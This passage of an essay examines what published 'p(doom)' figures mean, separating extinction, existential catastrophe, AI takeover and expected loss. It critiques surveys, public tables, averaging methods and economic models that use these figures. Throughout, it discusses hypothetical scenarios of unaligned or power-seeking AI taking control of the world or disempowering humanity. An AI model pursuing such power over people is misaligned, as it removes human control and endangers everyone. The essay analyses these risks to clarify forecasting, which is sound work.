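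The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050. A headline about the "chance of an AI disaster" could use any of these numbers.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is another survey with high figures, but over a much shorter period. Its 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk, from fraud and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The experts probably had overlapping disasters in mind, or ones much smaller than extinction.

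IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions these results alongside the tournament's 3% chance of extinction this century. The five-year risk can be higher than the risk for the whole century because the two figures describe different events.

Other surveys that seem to be about doom don't measure its probability. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reported how far 111 AI experts agreed with nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These percentages are shares of respondents, not chances of catastrophe, and someone could agree with the first statement while putting the chance of catastrophe at 1%.

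*The Economics of p(doom)* nevertheless cites Field as evidence about why experts disagree on p(doom). It places individual researchers on one scale, from Yann LeCun at 0%, through Hinton and Christiano at about 50%, to Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. It then gives an average forecast of 5% from the prediction site Metaculus for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. Christiano's 50% includes futures in which most people survive, so it differs from the 5% partly because the two figures cover different events.

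A survey question about the size of AI's impact has come closer to producing a graded figure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists divided their probabilities among the levels of a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Experts who had also taken part in 2025 now expected an average level of 8.06 by 2040, up from 7.86. Like an expected loss, this average weights each outcome by its probability. But the scale measures how much AI changes society, so a utopia and an extinction could both score 10.

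The panel's first report contained an error very like reading an expected loss as a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked panel members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the report presented as the probability of that scenario. But an expert certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would have given the same answer, while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it. After readers objected, the institute restored the figure's original meaning, according to its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

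## Tables and averages that mix the meanings

Lists of doom percentages gathered from interviews, posts and books combine answers to many different questions, whereas a survey asks everyone the same one. Four public lists of this kind are Aird's database, the AI Impacts table, PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, and a table in a volunteer-edited online encyclopedia's entry on p(doom). All four mix extinction with broader disasters. Only the first two are known to contain expected-loss figures about AI, and all of those come from Christiano.

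### Expected losses among probabilities

The main sheet of Aird's database lists seven estimates of the expected share of humanity's future lost to a particular danger. One is Christiano's 10%, which AI Impacts later put in its "Probability" column. The other six cover nuclear war, climate change and crop failures, so other people estimate risks this way too.

Aird calculated two of the figures from numbers published by the careers organization 80,000 Hours. For nuclear war, he multiplied 30% by 2–20%, apparently the chance of a significant war and the share of humanity's potential that it would destroy, and got 0.6–6%. For extreme climate change, he multiplied about 20% by 0.5–10% and got 0.1–2%. He noted both times that he might have misinterpreted the source.

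Toby Ord's figure for nuclear war comes from a calculation that looks the same. He put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5% and multiplied it by 2%, which gives 0.1%. But his 2% is the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential, not the share of that potential it would destroy. If a war were certain to destroy exactly 2% of that potential, a 5% chance of war would still give an expected loss of 0.1%, but the probability of existential catastrophe would be zero. A reader who sees only 0.1% in a spreadsheet can't tell which calculation produced it.

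Two more of the nuclear figures cover a single year. David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after global disasters, estimated that the risk of full-scale nuclear war reduces the potential of the far future by about 0.29% per year. Anders Sandberg adapted the model and got 0.051%. Someone who skims the column might think Denkenberger is three times as worried as Ord, whose 0.1% covers a century. If the yearly loss stayed the same for a hundred years, Denkenberger's figure would add up to about 25% of the future's value and Sandberg's to about 5%. Both figures are uncertain. Denkenberger based his estimate of the damage from a war on a survey of 31 researchers, and the seven who replied included him.

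### What the one published average combines

Aird's spreadsheet also contains a mean of 18.2% and a median of 17.6% for the risk from all causes over a century. Nobody seems to have published an average of the other three collections.

This average uses only estimates of total risk, so it excludes the expected losses, which all concern single dangers. But its eight estimates still describe several different events.

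| Event | Number of estimates | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4 | 1.3%, 6.9%, 20.5%, 29.6% |
| Existential catastrophe | 2 | 1.3%, 17.0% |
| End of our present civilization | 1 | 51.1% |
| "Global catastrophic risk" | 1 | 18.1% |

The highest figure comes from the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave present civilization no better than even odds of surviving the century. His estimate includes collapses that some people would survive and may rebuild from. Without it, the mean falls to 13.5%, while the median drops only to 17.0%.

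The four extinction estimates average 14.5% and the two for existential catastrophe average 9.1%. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so anyone consistent would rate it at least as likely. The extinction average is higher only because different people gave the two sets of estimates.

Converting every estimate to a risk per century required another assumption, that the risk is spread evenly over the years. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at 30% or more. The spreadsheet's formula uses exactly 30%, which gives 6.9% per century. Anyone who thinks most of the danger lies in the next few decades would reject that conversion.

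As precautions, Aird put conditional estimates and estimates of less extreme disasters on separate sheets, and he left out a number from the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, because its author had not meant it as an estimate. He warned that it is often hard to know exactly what someone was estimating, and that many estimators had probably seen each other's numbers. He also left out some answers by the AI researcher Adam Gleave about a "significant risk of harm" because he couldn't tell whether Gleave meant the chance that harm happens or the chance that a risk exists. AI Impacts included those answers as three separate rows.

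### Different events in one column

The AI Impacts table has 25 rows. Readers can sort them using the column headed "What is Estimated?", although a few could go in more than one group.

| What the row estimates | Rows | Lowest and highest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or humanity not surviving | 6 | 0.02 to about 1 |
| Existential catastrophe or existential risk | 8 | 0.05 to 0.77 |
| AI takeover or another loss of human control | 5 | 0.0005 to 0.35 |
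| Harm without a clear definition | 5 | 0.07 to 0.7 |
| Expected loss | 1 | 0.1 |

Fewer than a quarter of the rows are about extinction. Even a row labeled "existential catastrophe" may have little to do with death. Joseph Carlsmith's first estimate, 5% by 2070, is the product of six probabilities. The fifth is the chance that AI systems seeking power permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and the sixth, 95%, is the chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. None of the six conditions requires anyone to die. Peter Wildeford's figure for existential risk is 22%. In an earlier breakdown, which AI Impacts printed below the table, his total was 25%, and extinction caused by AI accounted for only about 1 percentage point of it.

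The estimates in the table are also based on different assumptions about what people will do. Rohin Shah appears three times, with 0.1 in 2019, 0.05 in 2020 and 0.33–0.7 in 2021. The 2021 range is higher because it is the chance of extinction if "literally no one" tries to address the problems with AI. AI Impacts sensibly marked the 2020 figure as his most recent, since the 2021 range was conditional.

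The May 2026 version of PauseAI's list has 31 entries: 22 people, four groups and five everyday dangers. A notice at the top says that definitions vary, that p(doom) most often refers to AI taking over from humanity, and that many people don't give a time period. The warning is fair, but few entries come with a definition, so readers usually can't tell which meaning a particular figure has.

Three of PauseAI's group figures come from research surveys, and each is for a different event. One appears to be the mean answer to Bensinger's question about a "drastically less" valuable future. Another is a 2023 mean from AI Impacts, which covers more than extinction. The third is the superforecasters' figure from a forecasting tournament, and it covers extinction alone. PauseAI labels the experts' 3% from the same tournament "AI x-risk", but that figure is also for extinction.

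The everyday dangers on the list, such as a gunshot wound to the chest and one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, make it easier to read every figure as a chance of death. With a six-shot revolver, that one pull kills the player about 17% of the time. The comparison is fair for someone who puts the probability of extinction at 17%, because everyone alive would face the same odds, but it is misleading for someone who gives a takeover a 17% chance and expects most people to survive it.

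Definitions can also disappear when somebody updates a list. In an earlier version of the page, PauseAI noted that the figure from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, "specifically means AI takeover". The 2026 version has no such note. PauseAI may have removed it when replacing the figure, but readers of the page can no longer tell which event Buterin had in mind.

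### Footnotes that change the number

As of December 2026, the encyclopedia table gives figures for 39 people in a single column headed "P(doom)". The article defines the term as the probability of existentially catastrophic outcomes, but acknowledges that the exact outcomes differ between predictions. Thirteen people have a footnote, though some footnotes only record a remark, such as Sam Altman's "big enough to take seriously", which appears in the column as ">0%". For the other 26, a reader has to open the source to find out what the person meant by the figure.

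Some of the footnotes change what the figures mean. Evan Hubinger's ">10%" is the chance of extinction within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at several organizations, gave 50%, but only if someone builds artificial superintelligence. If he thought there was a 60% chance of that, his overall figure would be 30%, assuming no danger from weaker AI.

Paul Christiano's entry is 50%, which the footnote correctly describes as his broad figure for humanity irreversibly messing up its future. The footnote then gives his chance of "human extinction" as about 20%, although his 20% was for the deaths of *most* humans. He thought the chance of extinction was close to that, so the mistake may change the number only slightly. Even so, a reader who checks the footnote will find an extinction probability that Christiano never gave.

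Holden Karnofsky's "10–90%" is the range of estimates he considers reasonable, but the table lists it as his own probability of doom. He was discussing a scenario in which people develop transformative AI very soon, and wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. Anyone who averaged the column using midpoints would give Karnofsky 50%.

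Scott Aaronson's "5–50%" depends on the definition of doom, according to the footnote, so he may be quite sure of his estimate for each definition. The AI Impacts table lists him at 2% for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. That figure is from 2023 and his views may have changed since, but both entries could also accurately reflect what he believes.

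Geoffrey Hinton's figure also varies between lists. PauseAI notes that he recently said "kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity and had earlier mentioned 10%. If a good outcome has a 50% chance, the other 50% includes mediocre futures as well as disasters. The encyclopedia table lists his estimate as 10–20% after accounting for other people's opinions, and more than 50% based on his own impression alone.

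The encyclopedia table also gives a misleading date, May 2025, for the 5–50% estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The cited source is an interview from May 2011, which an editor looked up in May 2025. *The Economics of p(doom)* mentions the same range in the present tense, next to recent figures from Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk.

### Averaging three different quantities

Suppose three researchers each report a doom figure for AI this century. Jonas gives 5% as the probability of extinction, Kira gives 30% as the probability of existential catastrophe, and Leo gives 10% as an expected loss. The average of the three numbers is 15%.

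To see what this 15% measures, suppose Jonas gives extinction a 5% chance and a catastrophe with survivors a 25% chance. Kira gives them 2% and 28%, and Leo gives them 1% and 10%. Suppose also that a catastrophe with survivors always loses 90% of the future's value, and that nothing else except extinction causes any loss.

| | Figure reported | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Expected loss |
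|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 5% | 5% | 30% | 27.5% |
| Kira | 30% | 2% | 30% | 27.2% |
| Leo | 10% | 1% | 11% | 10% |
| **Mean** | **15%** | **2.7%** | **23.7%** | **21.6%** |
| **Median** | **10%** | **2%** | **30%** | **27.2%** |

The 15% is more than five times the group's mean extinction probability but well below the mean for either of the other quantities. The reported figures are also misleading about who disagrees with whom. Jonas and Kira reported figures that differ by a factor of six, yet they give existential catastrophe the same probability. Leo's reported figure is twice Jonas's, but Leo is less worried than Jonas on every measure.

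Even without the extra information, the reported figures would still limit the possible probabilities. If extinction is a total loss and no outcome beats the baseline, Kira's extinction probability can be from 0% to 30% and Leo's from 0% to 10%, which puts the group's mean between 1.7% and 15%. The upper limit is the simple average of the reported figures, so a newspaper that printed that average as the group's estimate of extinction risk would be giving the highest value the mean could have. For existential catastrophe, with the threshold at half of the future's value, the mean could be from about 12% to 50%.

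### Medians and averaged odds

People often prefer a median to a mean because a few extreme answers can't move it very far. That helps when everyone has answered the same question. Here all three answers are sensible but measure different things, so taking the median doesn't solve the problem.

The median of the reported figures is 10%, which is Leo's expected loss. If Leo had reported 40%, the median would have been 30%, which is Kira's probability of existential catastrophe. The median therefore measures whichever quantity the middle respondent had in mind, and changing one person's answer can change which quantity that is.

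Some forecasters prefer to average odds. They convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), take the geometric mean (multiply the *n* odds together and take the *n*th root), and convert the result back into a probability. For Jonas, Kira and Leo, this gives 12%. It gives 2.2% for their actual extinction probabilities and 22% for their probabilities of existential catastrophe.

Averaging odds makes even less sense for expected losses than taking a mean, because odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, and Leo's 10% isn't the chance of anything happening. Someone who fears futures worse than extinction could report an expected loss of 120%, which the formula would turn into odds of −6.

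The choice of averaging method can change the result a lot even when the units match. Participants in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion debated how to average a set of simulated forecasts, all based on one survey, of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. Averaging the odds gave a risk of 1.6%, while an ordinary mean of the same forecasts gave 9.65%. One participant argued that averaging odds suits pooling different experts' opinions, but that a person unsure which of several risk estimates is correct should bet according to the ordinary mean. The dispute makes sense only because all the forecasts concerned the same event.

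### What valid pooling requires

A pooled probability needs estimates of the same event, over the same period and under the same conditions. Each person should count once, which would rule out using all three of Gleave's rows or all three of Shah's. Entries such as ">0%" must be excluded because they are not estimates. If only some people assumed that superintelligence will arrive, someone has to ask them how likely they think that is.

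Sorting an existing list by event doesn't make its averages comparable. AI Impacts marks 15 of its figures as the person's most recent. Three of those are about extinction and average 61%, while six are about existential catastrophe and average 24% (counting ranges at their midpoints). As in Aird's spreadsheet, extinction comes out as more likely even though it is the narrower event. Two of the three people in the extinction group are Eliezer Yudkowsky, at nearly 100%, and Andrew Critch, at 80%, so the difference mostly reflects who chose which definition. A fair comparison would require the same people to estimate both events.

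Pooling expected losses is harder, because the participants also need to share a baseline and a set of values. Hana's 18.5% and Ivan's 11% average to just under 15%, but that figure combines two moral views rather than two forecasts. It would be better to ask people how likely each outcome is, average those probabilities, and apply a stated set of losses to the result. Readers who value the outcomes differently could substitute their own losses.

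Even a well-defined average describes only the people in it. Many people on the lists know each other's figures, so the 39 names are not 39 independent judgments, and those who volunteer a p(doom) may be unusually worried about AI. Instead of averaging the estimates, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* groups people by their reasons, such as whether they think outside controls on AI can work. It still plots everyone on one scale from 0% to 100%, with a warning to be careful about direct comparisons.

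### What economic models take as input

Economists who weigh the benefits of AI against its dangers need a measure of risk for their formulas, and the wrong one can reverse their conclusions. The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied this trade-off in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The working paper's title and tables refer to "existential risk", but the input is an extinction probability.

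In one version of the model, society decides once whether to use advanced AI. If it does, every human dies at once with probability *δ*, and death counts as zero welfare. Using AI is worthwhile if

*U*₀ < (1 − *δ*) × *U*ₐᵢ

where *U*₀ is welfare without AI and *U*ₐᵢ is welfare with AI if everyone survives. Jones calculates the largest *δ* that would be worth accepting if AI raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. It is about 35% if the value falls slowly, 4.9% under a common assumption in economics, and 1.9% if it falls faster still.

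Someone might look up a p(doom) of 10%, compare it with the 4.9%, and conclude that AI isn't worth the risk. If the 10% is mostly disempowerment, the comparison counts survivors as dead. Using only the extinction probability errs the other way by ignoring everything survivors would lose.

An expected loss can replace *δ* in this formula if it is measured relative to *U*ₐᵢ. If *L* is that loss, expected welfare with AI is (1 − *L*) × *U*ₐᵢ by definition. Suppose there is a 2% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a takeover that halves people's welfare. The expected loss is then 7%. A planner who used the extinction probability would go ahead, because 2% is below the limit of 4.9%, but one who used the expected loss would not. The second planner is right by the model's standard, which is expected welfare.

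An expected loss can be used in the formula only if the person who supplies it uses the model's baseline and values. MacAskill measures his illustrative loss of 92% against the best feasible future, and putting it into the formula would rule out almost any technology. Christiano's 10% gives full weight to the distant future, whereas Jones's main calculations give later welfare less weight than present welfare.

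Jones points out that his model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because both give each individual a 10% chance of dying. The expected fraction of humans killed, which Christiano put near 20%, could therefore replace an extinction probability in the model without any conversion. Jones adds that many people feel the two risks are not equivalent, and that accounting for this could lead to more cautious limits.

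Small errors in a model's inputs can have large effects on its results. In a simpler version of the model, Jones considers a yearly extinction risk of either 1% or 2%, and calls both values "completely made up". If extra consumption loses its value slowly, the best policy at 1% is to use AI for 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about one in three. At 2%, the best policy is not to use it at all. Confusing one kind of doom figure with another could easily double the risk estimate.

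*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, uses figures from PauseAI's list. In a footnote, Growiec and Prettner write that individual p(doom) estimates typically refer to human extinction this century, although PauseAI's own notice gives AI takeover as the most common meaning. Their formula for p(doom) covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, but when they calculate welfare, they assume that a misaligned AI causes immediate extinction, and they value that outcome at zero. The calculation would therefore treat a high figure given because of disempowerment as a high probability that everybody dies.

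This affects their illustrations more than their main results. They match nine published figures to invented scenarios, and they warn readers not to attribute the details to the people quoted. For the main results they don't rely on anyone's estimate. Like Jones, they ask how large a risk a planner should accept. In their leading example, where AI raises growth to 30% a year, the answer is 0.28%. (The text gives 0.0028%, but the table has 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%.)

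How that limit compares with a published p(doom) depends on what "doom" means. In the example, a future without powerful AI is worth 99.72% as much as one with perfectly aligned AI, because extra consumption adds little welfare once people are rich. An AI takeover that left people consuming as much as they would have without AI would reduce welfare by only 0.28% in this model, where freedom and control have no value of their own. Amodei's 25% would be about 90 times the acceptable risk if it meant extinction, but if it meant takeovers of this kind, the expected loss would be 0.07% and the planner would go ahead.

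The example also shows that an expected loss can be far below the extinction probability under ordinary economic assumptions. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year, so the distant future barely counts. Growiec and Prettner calculate that the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the AI takeover. A person with those values who was certain of extinction 196 years after the takeover could report an expected loss of 0.28% and an extinction probability of 100%.

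## Forecasts that list each bad outcome separately, and the dispute over a single number

A few people have given separate probabilities for extinction and for other AI disasters, which lets a reader calculate how much of their "doom" is extinction. The share ranges from about 5% to at least 75%, so no fixed factor converts a doom percentage into a probability of extinction.

### Wildeford's five disasters

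Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, divided the possible futures up to 2100 into 13 scenarios, and AI Impacts reprinted the list. Five of them are disasters involving AI.

| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| An unaligned AI gains sole control of the world | 13% |
| AI is broadly aligned with human values, but the abuse of animals or digital minds is an existential catastrophe | 7% |
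| A group of people takes over the world using AI | 4% |
| An unaligned AI causes complete human extinction | 1% |
| A group of people takes over using AI and causes complete human extinction | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **25.2%** |

Extinction makes up 1.2 of the 25.2 points, or just under 5%. Reporting the total as the chance that everyone dies would overstate Wildeford's extinction estimate by a factor of 21.

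The 7% is an unusual entry because humans might do very well in those futures. Someone with the same expectations who didn't care about animals or digital minds would report a total of 18.2%. Someone who used "doom" only for AI systems seizing power or killing everyone on their own initiative would report 14%. Extinction makes up about 7% of either total.

The 1.2% isn't Wildeford's chance that most people die, either. He doesn't specify in his list how many people survive when an unaligned AI gains control, so the 13% could include futures in which billions die and a few million live on.

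Wildeford didn't estimate how much value each disaster would destroy, but readers can add their own numbers. Suppose a longtermist thinks control by an unaligned AI would lose 90% of the future's value, and that the abuse scenario and a human takeover would each lose half. If extinction counts as a total loss, the expected loss from the five scenarios is 18.4%. Someone who cares only about people's quality of life might put the losses at 30% for control by an unaligned AI, zero for the abuse scenario and 20% for a human takeover, which makes the expected loss 5.9%. The same forecasts therefore give an extinction probability of 1.2%, an existential catastrophe probability of 25.2%, and an expected loss that depends on how bad the reader thinks each outcome would be.

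The 13 entries add up to 100.5%, so the details shouldn't be taken too seriously. AI Impacts gives no breakdown of Wildeford's later total of 22%, so it's unclear whether his estimate for extinction also fell.

### Buterin, Christiano and a commenter

Vitalik Buterin, by contrast, seems to expect that doom would mostly mean extinction. On Doom Debates, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, he put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%, according to a commenter who discussed the episode. If he meant extinction caused by AI, it accounts for at least three-quarters of his p(doom).

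The commenter thought this share was much too high and compared it with Christiano's 2023 figures and with his or her own.

| | Broad disaster | Extinction | Extinction's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildeford | 25.2% by 2100 | 1.2% by 2100 | 5% |
| The commenter | 60%, no deadline given | 10% by 2050 | At least 17% |
| Christiano | 46% within 10 years of powerful AI | At most 20% in the same period | At most 43% |
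| Buterin | About 12%, no deadline given | At least 9% by 2050 | At least 75% |

Applying one person's extinction share to another person's doom total gives absurd results. Wildeford's 5% share and Buterin's 12% total would imply a 0.6% chance of extinction, less than a fifteenth of the figure Buterin gave. Buterin's 75% share would raise Wildeford's extinction figure from 1.2% to 19%. Wildeford's doom total is twice Buterin's, but his extinction figure is less than a seventh as large.

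The different deadlines make the shares less comparable than they look. Buterin and the commenter counted extinction only up to 2050, so if they think it could also happen later, their shares would be higher without that deadline. Christiano's ten years begin when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2045, half of that period falls after 2050.

The commenter guessed that Christiano's share was below 30%, because a disaster that kills most people might not kill everyone. That is possible, but Christiano had treated the probabilities of those two outcomes as very similar, at least for deaths without a takeover, so his share could be close to 43%.

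Part of the spread comes from what each person counts as a disaster, and part from a disagreement about what AI systems would do after a takeover, which can divide even people who agree on how likely a takeover is. Christiano thinks people's survival depends mainly on whether those systems care about humans at least a little. Others who expect survivors argue that an AI with weak concern for humanity would give up very little by sparing people, since it could leave them the Solar System and keep billions of galaxies. A critic replied that even AI systems with very human-like minds would probably wipe people out, judging by how humans have treated other species.

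### One blogger's 2.6%

The meaning of a doom figure can also shift within a single essay. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Bentham's Bulldog thought this far too confident and multiplied five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone badly:

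- 90% that someone builds superintelligent AI agents
- 30% that ordinary training fails to align them
- 30% that better alignment methods fail too
- 40% that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss
- 80% that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone

The product is 2.6%. In the review, the blogger first describes this as their p(doom), meaning the chance that misaligned AI kills *or disempowers* everyone. The blogger later calls the same 2.6% a "credence in extinction from misalignment", then soon afterwards again includes a world no longer in human hands in the outcome. MacAskill, whom the blogger also quotes, gave a range of 1% to 40% for AI takeover.

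Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, cleared this up while writing a reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He paraphrased the five steps to the blogger, who agreed with his wording. It says that the remaining 2.6% of worlds have an existential catastrophe in which all humans die "or are otherwise radically disempowered". The broad reading is therefore correct, and "extinction" was a slip. The blogger's extinction probability could be anything up to 2.6%. Applying Wildeford's share gives about 0.1%, and applying Buterin's gives about 2%.

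The slip affects one of the review's most striking claims, that readers are much more likely to die from a misaligned superintelligence killing everyone than in a car accident. The 2.6% can't support that comparison without an estimate of how many disasters have survivors. It also covers too long a period. Harms asked when superintelligence might arrive, and the blogger said he meant any time until the very distant future, so some of the 2.6% may fall centuries after every reader has died.

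The 2.6% also doesn't cover everything the blogger fears from AI. He gave a separate figure of about 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment that people cause by using AI in other ways. The two figures add up to roughly 10%, about four times the number he calls his p(doom).

His expected loss is probably even larger. He wrote that most of the value at stake is lost in futures that are merely worse than they could have been, and that he considers this the more pressing threat, but he didn't put a number on it. If the other 90% of futures fell short by only a fifth on average, they would add 18 points to the expected loss, compared with at most about 10 from the disasters.

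The low figure also depends on people doing something about the danger. If nobody found better alignment methods or shut down a dangerous AI, the blogger's other three probabilities would give 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 22%. This is why Harms objects to the argument "we might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low." A low total can come from a high chance that humanity holds back or from a high chance that superintelligence is safe.

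Breaking a forecast into parts can introduce errors. Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the "multiple stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for making an event look unlikely by listing many steps, giving each a moderate probability, and overlooking other routes to the same result. The five steps leave out gradual disempowerment, for example. A list of separate scenarios like Wildeford's can instead produce too high an estimate, since each new scenario adds to the total. Such a list can also omit scenarios, and Wildeford left just 0.05% for existential risks that nobody has thought of, which seems low for a forecast that runs to 2100.

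### Objections to a single number

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* argues that the term leads people to debate the wrong question. Two people who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone within ten years may really disagree about whether language models can ever become generally intelligent. A disagreement about what happens once superintelligence exists is more likely to be about how hard alignment is. King advises people to name the exact class of events they mean. With audiences unused to probabilities, he would say "it's risky" instead of giving numbers, because a strange claim expressed in a strange way is easy to dismiss.

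Wildeford's and Buterin's figures support the complaint about ambiguity. But each man's meaning became clear once he gave two numbers, so the figures don't show that probabilities are the problem.

Yudkowsky complained about p(doom) and suggested asking people what minimum policy would prevent extinction. One participant in a discussion of his views thought it would be crazy never to give a probability of AI takeover, but agreed that p(doom) was a problem. The participant said it could mean takeover, extinction from any cause, extinction because of a takeover, or the loss of all value in the future, and that these have quite different probabilities. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky's question was vague too, because it didn't say who would carry out the policy or how low the remaining risk had to be.

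Ambiguity can also make a position look more moderate than it is. Someone can give doom a 20% chance while privately seeing a 90% or higher chance that AI systems will take nearly all of the reachable universe and leave humanity comfortable in what remains. That outcome is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but the speaker may not call it doom. Ben Mann of Anthropic has put x-risk at 0–10%, which would be unusually optimistic if he meant x-risk in Bostrom's sense but more ordinary if he meant extinction. Some people use "x-risk" to mean everyone dying and "doom" to mean a bad future that people survive.

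A narrow definition can also hide mass death. One critic of p(doom) has met people who put their p(doom) at about zero because they think AI might kill 99.999% of humanity but would keep thousands alive for science or for trade with aliens. With eight billion people alive, about 80,000 would survive. Replacing "doom" with "extinction" therefore isn't enough by itself, because the probability of extinction can leave out deaths that matter to someone wondering about their own chances.

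The same critic says one person might give two different numbers. Whenever he tries to describe in detail how the development of superintelligence could go well, he fails, and in that sense his p(doom) is 100%. After allowing for his own ignorance and for other people's views, he gives a much lower figure. He would want an average of people's estimates to use his 100%, because the lower figure already includes other people's views and would count them twice. Asking which event someone has in mind wouldn't reveal this difference.

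In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects to the numbers themselves. When the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10%, most non-technical people assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Defining the event more carefully wouldn't answer this objection, which applies even more strongly to detailed forecasts. Wildeford's 0.04% for a nanotechnology disaster looks much more precise than "about 10%" but has no better evidence behind it. The best defence of such numbers is that they describe a person's beliefs and don't measure anything in the world, and speakers can say so.

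### What a rough number can still show

Shapira defends asking guests for their p(doom) because many of them disagree enormously. If everyone's figure were between 10% and 90%, he says, arguing about 30% versus 70% would waste time. But more than a third of his guests either dispute the use of probabilities here or give a figure he considers crazy, such as 0.1%. He mentions a debate in which the physicist Max Tegmark said more than 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball said less than 0.1%, a gap he thought explained most of their disagreement about policy.

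Different definitions probably can't account for the large gap between Tegmark's and Ball's figures. Suppose Tegmark meant any existential catastrophe, Ball meant extinction, and extinction made up only 5% of Tegmark's figure, as it does of Wildeford's. Tegmark's extinction probability would still be above 4%, more than 40 times Ball's.

Shapira's 10% to 90% range works less well for people near its lower edge. Wildeford is inside it at 25% and far outside it at 1.2%. Bentham's Bulldog is outside it at 2.6% but just inside if he adds the other AI dangers. Even a very low answer may result from the definition used, as with people who expect AI to spare a few thousand humans. A host who hears "0.1%" would still have to ask what the guest expects to happen to everyone else.

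The phrase "a 30% chance that AI kills everyone" conveys the danger at least as well as "a p(doom) of 30%", and both are more informative than a word such as "high". A climate scientist and an AI researcher may both call the danger "high" when only the AI researcher expects to be killed by it.

Another defence is that the figures are too rough for the distinction to matter. One commenter argued that two people may mean different things by 50%, but the number is alarming either way. That seems right for 50%. Even if extinction made up only a twentieth of it, the chance of everyone dying would be over 2%, about the level of risk that Bentham's Bulldog calls insane.

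The difference between doom and extinction is larger than the imprecision of the estimates for some people but not for others. Christiano's answers could vary by a factor of two from one day to another. Buterin's two figures differ by less than that, at most a factor of 1.3. Christiano's own differ by a factor of at least 2.3, slightly more than his daily variation, and Wildeford's by a factor of 21. Rough guesses can also be too high or too low, so some of the errors cancel out when many people answer. The errors from reading doom as extinction don't cancel, because they all overstate the risk of extinction.

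Christiano says the chance of everyone literally dying matters little to his own priorities, which is reasonable for someone trying to prevent AI takeover. If his work made every kind of takeover a tenth less likely, it would cut both the expected deaths and the other expected losses from takeover by a tenth, whatever the ratio between them.

The remark holds only partly for Wildeford's list. AI accounts for 1.2 of the 1.4 percentage points he explicitly assigns to human extinction, with nuclear war making up the rest, so AI comes first on either measure. Takeovers by groups of people make up a sixth of his total for AI disasters and a sixth of the extinction risk within that total. But the abuse of animals and digital minds makes up more than a quarter of the total and none of the extinction risk. A funder trying to reduce existential catastrophe might therefore spend a lot on that problem,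 while one trying to prevent human extinction would spend nothing on it.

### A form for reporting a forecast

Most of these misunderstandings would disappear if speakers, or the people quoting them, answered a few questions when they gave the percentage. The table shows the answers for the forecast that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted in September 2026.

| Question | Hubinger's forecast |
|---|---|
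| What is the event? | AI kills all humans |
| How likely is it? | More than 10%, with no upper limit given |
| By when? | Within a decade, so by September 2036 |
| Under what conditions? | None stated, so presumably with whatever precautions people actually take |
| Does the event include futures with survivors? | No, and the forecast gives no separate figure for them |
| What is the expected loss, if the speaker means one? | Not given |

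The blanks show that Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers only some of what could go wrong with AI. It excludes a takeover with survivors and an extinction in 2040. If extinction is a total loss and no outcome is better than the baseline, a reader can infer only that Hubinger's expected loss from AI should also be above 10%.

Shendruk's article quotes Hubinger's words "within the next decade" but then describes the forecast as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which cuts the period from ten years to about four. Writing down the deadline would have prevented this mistake.

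A writer can answer the first three questions in one sentence, without printing the whole table: "Hubinger gives AI a more than 10% chance of killing everyone by September 2036." Someone who uses a term repeatedly can define it once, as Gowers did for "x-risk" in a parenthesis near the start of his post.

The form also helps readers identify an expected loss. Christiano's 10% from 2019 would go in the last row instead of the first two. He would also have had to state which dangers it covered, what future he was comparing with, and how bad he thought a future with survivors would be.
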